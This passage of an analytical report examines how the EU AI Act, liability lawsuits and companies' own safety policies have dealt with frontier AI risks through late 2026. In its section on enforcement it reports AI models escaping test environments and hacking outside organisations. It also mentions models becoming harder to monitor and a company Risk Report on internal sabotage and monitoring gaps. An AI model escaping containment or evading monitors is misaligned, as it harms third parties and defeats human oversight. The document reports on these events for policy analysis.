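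Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt them. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Apart from the last two, these are close to the risks the pessimists listed.

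The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can add a model trained with less compute if it considers the model equally dangerous, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. This flexibility partly addresses Newsom's complaint about small models.

The instruction to "assess and reduce the risks" is vague, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. Companies that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply. In *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission also suggested that signing could reduce paperwork.

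The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for developers to write a framework for judging and reducing the risks, report to the regulator on each new model before release, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes some of the more mundane requirements, such as stopping employees from sharing accounts and guarding against insiders who might steal a model. Much of this resembles the companies' own safety policies, but a regulator can now question the companies about it.

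The prediction that France, Germany and Italy would reduce the rules to self-regulation was mostly wrong. They did get a voluntary code, but the law behind it carries fines. Developers still control much of the evidence because they assess their own models and report the results. Of the laws in force by late 2026, this one comes closest to what Barnett expected, although his forecast was about the United States.

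OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Developers haven't left Europe, and Mistral signed the code that details the duties France and Germany had wanted to spare it. OpenAI has set up a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for people who think it is breaking the code's copyright chapter. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can count the start-ups that founders decided not to create. The prediction was also about strict rules, and no developer has yet felt the effects of the strictest parts of these. The Commission couldn't fine a model developer until August 2026.

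### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendments did not change the duties for frontier models, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, although people often describe them as a postponement of the whole law.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
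| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |
| **Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk** | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
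| **Commission's power to enforce those duties** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their own authorities. It chose fixed dates, so late standards alone won't cause another delay. The Omnibus also introduced stronger enforcement tools.

The rules for uses, the original core of the law, were delayed by a year or more, while the rules for models, which were almost dropped, stayed on schedule. This is nearly the reverse of what the three governments wanted in 2023. It also conflicts with what Narayanan and Kapoor want, which is for governments to regulate high-stakes uses and regulate the models themselves only lightly.

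### Letters before fines

The European AI Office, set up within the Commission in 2024, enforces the duties for general-purpose models. It starts by asking a developer for documents and explanations. If the answers are inadequate, it can run its own evaluation of the model, and the developer has to give it access. It can then demand changes to reduce the risks. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's law allows for a violation.

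The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests concerned copyright and missing summaries of training material rather than safety. A separate set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release.

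It isn't entirely clear how binding the letters were. They were titled "Simple request for information", and under the law's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they risk a fine if they answer and mislead the regulator. However, Mondaq describes requests for information in general as legally binding, and those sent to model developers must include a warning about fines for incomplete or misleading answers. A company that treated one as optional would be taking quite a risk.

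The AI Office has few people to read the replies. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told an MEP that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Two other counts are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people in July, and *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) put the whole office at around 125 in October.

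The AI Office therefore probably has fewer than 40 technical staff working on frontier models, to cover every major developer in the world. Britain's AISI is more than twice that size, though it lacks the AI Office's legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office has had trouble recruiting.

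Politics may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the United States imposed export controls. An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, and said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The official may be too pessimistic, since the Commission fined Google €890 million in July for breaking its digital competition rules. But Europe could probably cope with a dispute over search results more easily than with losing a leading AI model.

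### Escaping from the test

Because the Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, it raised a legal question that the negotiators of 2023 had not settled. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. Foo (2026) reported that both companies briefed the Commission before its powers took effect. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said that the first requests to advanced developers included a question about whether they ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape.

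Lawyers doubted that the AI Act covered these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the law, also thought it didn't cover testing and said this left Europeans "unprotected". They wanted the EU to revive the liability rules it had shelved.

The Commission disagreed. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one of its officials said it would not apply the law to the testing itself, but the law would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. This reading is sensible given the law's purpose but perhaps stretches its wording, and a court may have to decide. The exemption could be a weaker defence for OpenAI than it seems, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already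 on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the law didn't apply to the model yet.

The people who predicted that the law would be obsolete were therefore partly right. In May 2026, even before these incidents, MEPs had called the EU's rules inadequate for models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The law focuses on when a company puts a model on the market, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before that point. Still, "obsolete" is too strong. The negotiators had included loss of control among the risks developers must manage, and Benifei said they had correctly anticipated agents going rogue. The word would fit the 2021 draft, with its list of uses, much better.

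By late November, enforcement had not gone beyond asking companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also wanted the EU to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. The Commission had meanwhile asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the AI Office will have trouble judging such models even when developers give it full access.

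## Could existing law and regulators absorb the harms?

The AI Act and the American state laws set special rules for frontier AI, but many optimists doubt that it needs them. People injured by a careless company can already sue it for negligence. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. Companies may not mislead their customers or pirate books, and regulators already police hiring, lending and medicine. None of these rules has an exception for AI. These optimists therefore expect courts and agencies to deal with AI's harms as they appear, and "AI as Normal Technology" largely agrees.

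On 25 April 2023, four American agencies said in a joint statement on bias and discrimination that existing "legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). The agencies were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's civil rights division. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Lawyers writing on JD Supra thought the statement contained nothing new, and read it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a broad AI law soon.

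But a law can apply to a harm without doing much about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the bolder claim that courts and existing agencies should usually try to deal with AI's harms before lawmakers write new rules for the technology. Four kinds of harm now have enough of a record to test this claim.

### A price for pirated books

Copyright was the biggest success for those who expected existing law to handle AI's harms. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on pirated books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, but did not excuse the use of illegal copies. Anthropic had downloaded millions of illegal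 copies, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and lawyers on both sides called the settlement the largest copyright recovery in American history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

This required no change in the law. But a settlement sets no precedent, and this one left open whether companies need permission to train on copyrighted work. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would often be illegal. A judge in Delaware had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used another company's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The Anthropic settlement also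 faces several appeals, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The payment probably didn't slow Anthropic much, since the company announced $13 billion of new investment in the same month it agreed to settle.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

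On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let much of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She separated what the chatbots said from how the company had designed the app. Courts don't generally treat words or ideas as products, but the plaintiff, Garcia, also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters mimic human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects like these. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. She also found that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On free speech, she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the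 chatbot's output was speech.

At this stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No jury tested them, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). Lawyers still disagree about how much the ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a finding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, treats the question as still open.

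OpenAI is now fighting over the same question. Matt and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI blames Adam's death at least partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A San Francisco court is handling the case together with eleven similar ones. Lawyers described eight of the cases when they asked the court to combine them, and five of those involved deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In Florida, survivors of a 2025 university shooting and victims' families are also suing OpenAI. The company told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT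 can't be a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). It was still asking for dismissal in late November.

State governments have found a way around some of this. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Texas had followed by the end of that month, using its existing law on deceptive trade practices, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying without basis that its products were safe. A case about marketing depends less on whether a chatbot is a product. Iowa also included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, an unusual attempt to use ordinary state law against something close to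 loss of control.

### Where the old laws ran out

Sexual deepfakes, AI-made images of a real person naked or having sex, fit the prediction worst. They began spreading on Reddit in late 2017. Many laws against "revenge porn" covered only real images of the victim. Copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, and defamation is hard to prove when everyone knows the picture is fake. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

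So legislators wrote new laws. Virginia made sharing such images a crime in 2019, and Britain did so in January 2024. The US Congress took until 2025 to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing them a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The EU's ban on AI systems that make them took effect only on 2 December 2026. Optimists who trust legislatures to fill gaps can claim these laws as a slow success, but the laws fit less well with the view that existing law was enough.

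### Old law, new enforcers

American discrimination law applied to automated decisions without being rewritten. In August 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The alleged rule was a fixed age limit, which barely counts as AI. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI model for judging loan applications disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A potentially much larger case concerns Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim.

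These are small sums for such large industries, and federal enforcement then weakened. Intent is hard to prove when an algorithm discriminates, so these cases often rely on "disparate impact", the principle that a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it hurts one group more without a good reason. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. By then the EEOC had taken down its guidance on AI in hiring, and the four officials whom Hunton Andrews Kurth lists as issuing the 2023 joint statement had all left office. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, and the FTC opened an investigation of the leading AI labs in 2026. But the prediction that regulators would use their existing powers failed the durability test here, even though Congress hadn't repealed anything.

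### Two years at best

The delays below run from the harm to the first settlement or law that dealt with it.

| Harm | When it happened or began | First remedy | Delay | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirated books** (Anthropic) | Early 2021, when the downloads began | $1.5 billion settlement, approved July 2026 | About 5½ years | No |
| **Chatbot-linked death** (Garcia) | February 2024 | Settlement agreed in January 2026 | Just under 2 years | No |
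| **Sexual deepfakes** | Late 2017 | Virginia's law, July 2019; federal law, May 2025 | About 1½ years in one state, 7½ nationally | Yes |
| **Automated hiring** (iTutorGroup) | 2020 | $365,000 settlement, August 2023 | About 3 years | No |

The table leaves out unresolved cases, so it makes the courts look faster than they are. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. A company can also withdraw a product before a court rules on it. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died in February 2026. OpenAI removed the model she had used, GPT-4o, from its consumer app one day after her death, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

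### Does liability work in advance?

Defenders of liability would say that these delays miss the point, because the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do before anyone gets hurt. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and an insurer can charge a reckless company more. The Wan case offers a hint of this. The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's rulebook for its models treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule, while its guidance on medical advice is weaker. Perhaps OpenAI set its firmest limits where it expected the most expensive lawsuits. (Or perhaps copyrighted text is just easier to recognise than bad medical advice.)

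Deterrence can also go too far. FIRE, a free-speech group, cites the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on a faulty encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because liability might make authors afraid to write about anything practical. FIRE expects AI companies facing broad liability to withhold useful answers for the same reason. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the Garcia ruling, sees a possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though nothing close to that has happened.

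Deterrence is weaker when victims can't prove what caused their injuries, and the developer usually holds the evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its duties caused the AI output that did the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These are the rules that Benifei and his colleagues wanted back.

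The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, which largely settles for Europe a question that American courts are still arguing about. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody had been able to use it by 4 December. It also doesn't cover discrimination.

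### A bill nobody could pay

The optimists' prediction that existing law and regulators could absorb the harms fits the case of pirated books well, because authors could identify the copying and Anthropic could afford to pay. It fits hiring and deaths linked to chatbots less well, because enforcement depends on who is in office and causation is hard to prove. It barely applies to catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

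Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets is about to release a model that has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer can lose no more than its $200 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and fear of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that. If the disaster killed most people, there might also be no courts left to hear a claim.

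Smaller companies have even less to lose. Garcia's complaint alleged that Google refused in 2021 to release an early chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that two of its engineers then left to found Character.AI. If this is right, Google's refusal only moved the risk to a start-up. Google later rehired the two engineers as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would have their own reasons to inspect developers before anything went wrong. But insurers, like developers, can't pay unlimited claims, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. American nuclear plants must carry insurance, but federal law caps their liability, and a regulator also licenses and inspects them.

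The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Developers would pay for their near misses while they could still afford to. It's a good idea, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss. A hack that did $1 million of damage would therefore usually cost the developer less than $11 million in total, even if it had nearly caused something far worse.

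## Did the companies' own promises and ownership structures bind them?

Lawsuits can't do much about a disaster whose damages no company could pay, so a lot has depended on AI companies restraining themselves. Most leading developers now have a frontier safety policy, a published statement of which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also have unusual ownership structures, in which a nonprofit or a trust chooses directors who are supposed to look after the public as well as investors.

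Sceptics expected companies to keep their promises only until doing so hurt their business. Supporters thought that a promise made early, while the danger and the sacrifice were both distant, would be hard to abandon later, and that governments could turn the good ones into law. The best evidence comes from the few episodes since 2023 in which a company had to choose between its commitments and its money or competitive position, because both views predict that companies will keep easy promises.

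### From a threshold to a pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and models at the time appeared to be ASL-2. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, ASL-3 covers models that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks do, or that show some early ability to act on their own.

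The policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous capability, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon.
2. Its staff test new models for that capability, and repeat the tests at least every three months as the models improve.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must protect it to the standard of the next level, with better blocks on dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
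4. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must pause the training of more powerful models until they are.

Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could rewrite the policy. Nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic hoped the policy would still give staff a deadline for building safeguards, shame or inspire competitors into doing the same, and show governments when to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar policies within months.

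### Hubinger against Campos

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy and had previously spent three years at MIRI, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the campaign for a pause in AI development but thought campaigners lacked a coherent policy, because they seldom explained what should start or end a pause. Under a scaling policy, he argued, a pause starts when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards and ends when the safeguards are adequate. He also thought companies would accept such a policy more easily, since they would have to stop only if the danger turned out to be real.

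Siméon Campos (2023) replied eleven days later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He thought the policy lacked basic parts of risk management that other industries already use, was too optimistic, and let companies oversell what they were doing. He argued that Anthropic couldn't rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction from an ASL-3 model, and that "catastrophic scaling" would therefore be a more honest name. Campos wanted companies to call these documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top that they were voluntary.

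Paul Christiano, who later joined the American testing centre, took a position between them. He argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even a preliminary policy reduces risk, because it makes protective work urgent and a pause more likely. But he didn't consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

Much of this depends on whether the company would carry out the fourth step. Hubinger's argument holds only if the company stops when stopping hurts it most. If the company won't, the policy might still produce better safeguards, but Campos was right to object to how the policy was promoted.

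### The safeguards did come on

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, starting with Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model was past the threshold for help with biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it was. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy behind these safeguards made it build the classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it's believable, because the classifiers exist and other companies have since built similar ones.

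The week before, however, Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet. The policy already did not require it to protect model weights from the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders more generally, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor, and perhaps no start-up could have stopped a determined spy on its own staff. Still, meeting a standard it had loosened a week earlier is weak evidence that the policy bound the company.

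A similar problem affected an earlier promise, Anthropic's 2023 commitment to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Hubinger, speaking for himself and not the company, rejected a later charge of negligence over this promise. He pointed out that the policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. But a threshold only determines when stronger safeguards are due. In February 2026 Anthropic still described the safeguards for higher levels as largely undefined, so it had kept at most half of the promise.

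Smaller lapses followed the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had skipped some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the danger minimal, which seems right. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The version it sells to everyone else refuses advanced requests of this kind. This is one of the clearest cases of a threshold changing a product, and it presumably cost OpenAI some sales to security firms. But the threshold affected the terms of the release much more than its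 timing, since customers began to get Astra two days later. (OpenAI afterwards shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.)

The supporters were therefore right that policies can lead a company to adopt safeguards it might otherwise have put off. In each of these cases, the company could comply and still sell the model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies left themselves room to relax their safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, for cases where another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks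 had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic went much further on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new version replaced this commitment with promises that depend mostly on what competitors do, listed in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

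| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
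| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | Nothing about delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation in which people worry most about a race, which is also the most likely one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

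Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade others to act, but tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For instance, the research organisation RAND considers its standard for security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

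These rested on a collective-action argument that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

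The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in September 2023, when it also had close rivals. The difference by 2026 was that the policy's more demanding levels were getting near, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was restructuring the policy before it reached them. The sceptics had predicted almost exactly this, although the company deserves some credit for changing the rule in public instead of quietly breaking it.

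It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds. A company can avoid formally breaking that promise by rewriting the thresholds, which suggests the promise was always a weak constraint.

Anthropic's explanation directly contradicts Barnett, who had expected governments to respond by default as AI improved. The company wrote that effective government engagement is "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Anthropic had an interest in believing this, because government inaction helped to excuse its retreat. It also wrote this before members of Congress introduced their frontier AI bills that summer.

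### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 is meant to make Anthropic explain itself more. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on what its models can do, what could go wrong, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted anything important. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

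The reports contain information that outsiders would otherwise struggle to get. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has chapters on how an AI model could sabotage the company from within, how staff monitor the models they use internally, and where that monitoring falls short. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, questioned the methods behind one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

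One section of the policy does constrain Anthropic somewhat. If the company wants to justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that appoints most of the board must both approve the Risk Report. An ordinary report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but in November 2026 it still postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to raise its safety and security standards. Around the same time it announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The policy therefore still has triggers, but the delay was voluntary and Anthropic could choose to end it.

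California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, could have given these promises legal force. But Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology and its delay of Mythos. He and Calvin can both be right, because a company can make real sacrifices while avoiding binding commitments to make more.

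### Marks from outsiders

Companies had made looser promises before any of these policies existed. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, publishing what their models could and couldn't do, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

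Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen in 2025 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. Companies that disclosed nothing may still have kept their promises, as they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but without disclosure nobody outside can hold them to those promises.

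OpenAI's high score also does not account for a more specific pledge it made in July 2023, to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured for work on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, the two leaders of that work had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded their team. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to that share.

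The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies agreed to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. xAI had only a draft, and missed its own deadline for finishing it. The result is better than the count suggests, because the twelve included nearly all the Western companies at the frontier. Although nobody could enforce the commitments, they led companies such as Meta and Amazon to write down which dangers would make them stop.

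The policies were poor, however. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and found none better than "weak". Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Campos founded SaferAI, so its harsh marks are no surprise. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both slipped since the group's October 2024 ratings, and SaferAI applied much the same standards both times.

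The best-known dispute over compliance involved Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to be open about its testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the model stayed on sale throughout.

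### Five days at OpenAI

An ownership structure should be harder to escape than a promise, because it gives somebody legal power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its few directors, who held no shares, could on paper shut down the whole business. They owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors could earn only a capped return, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat.

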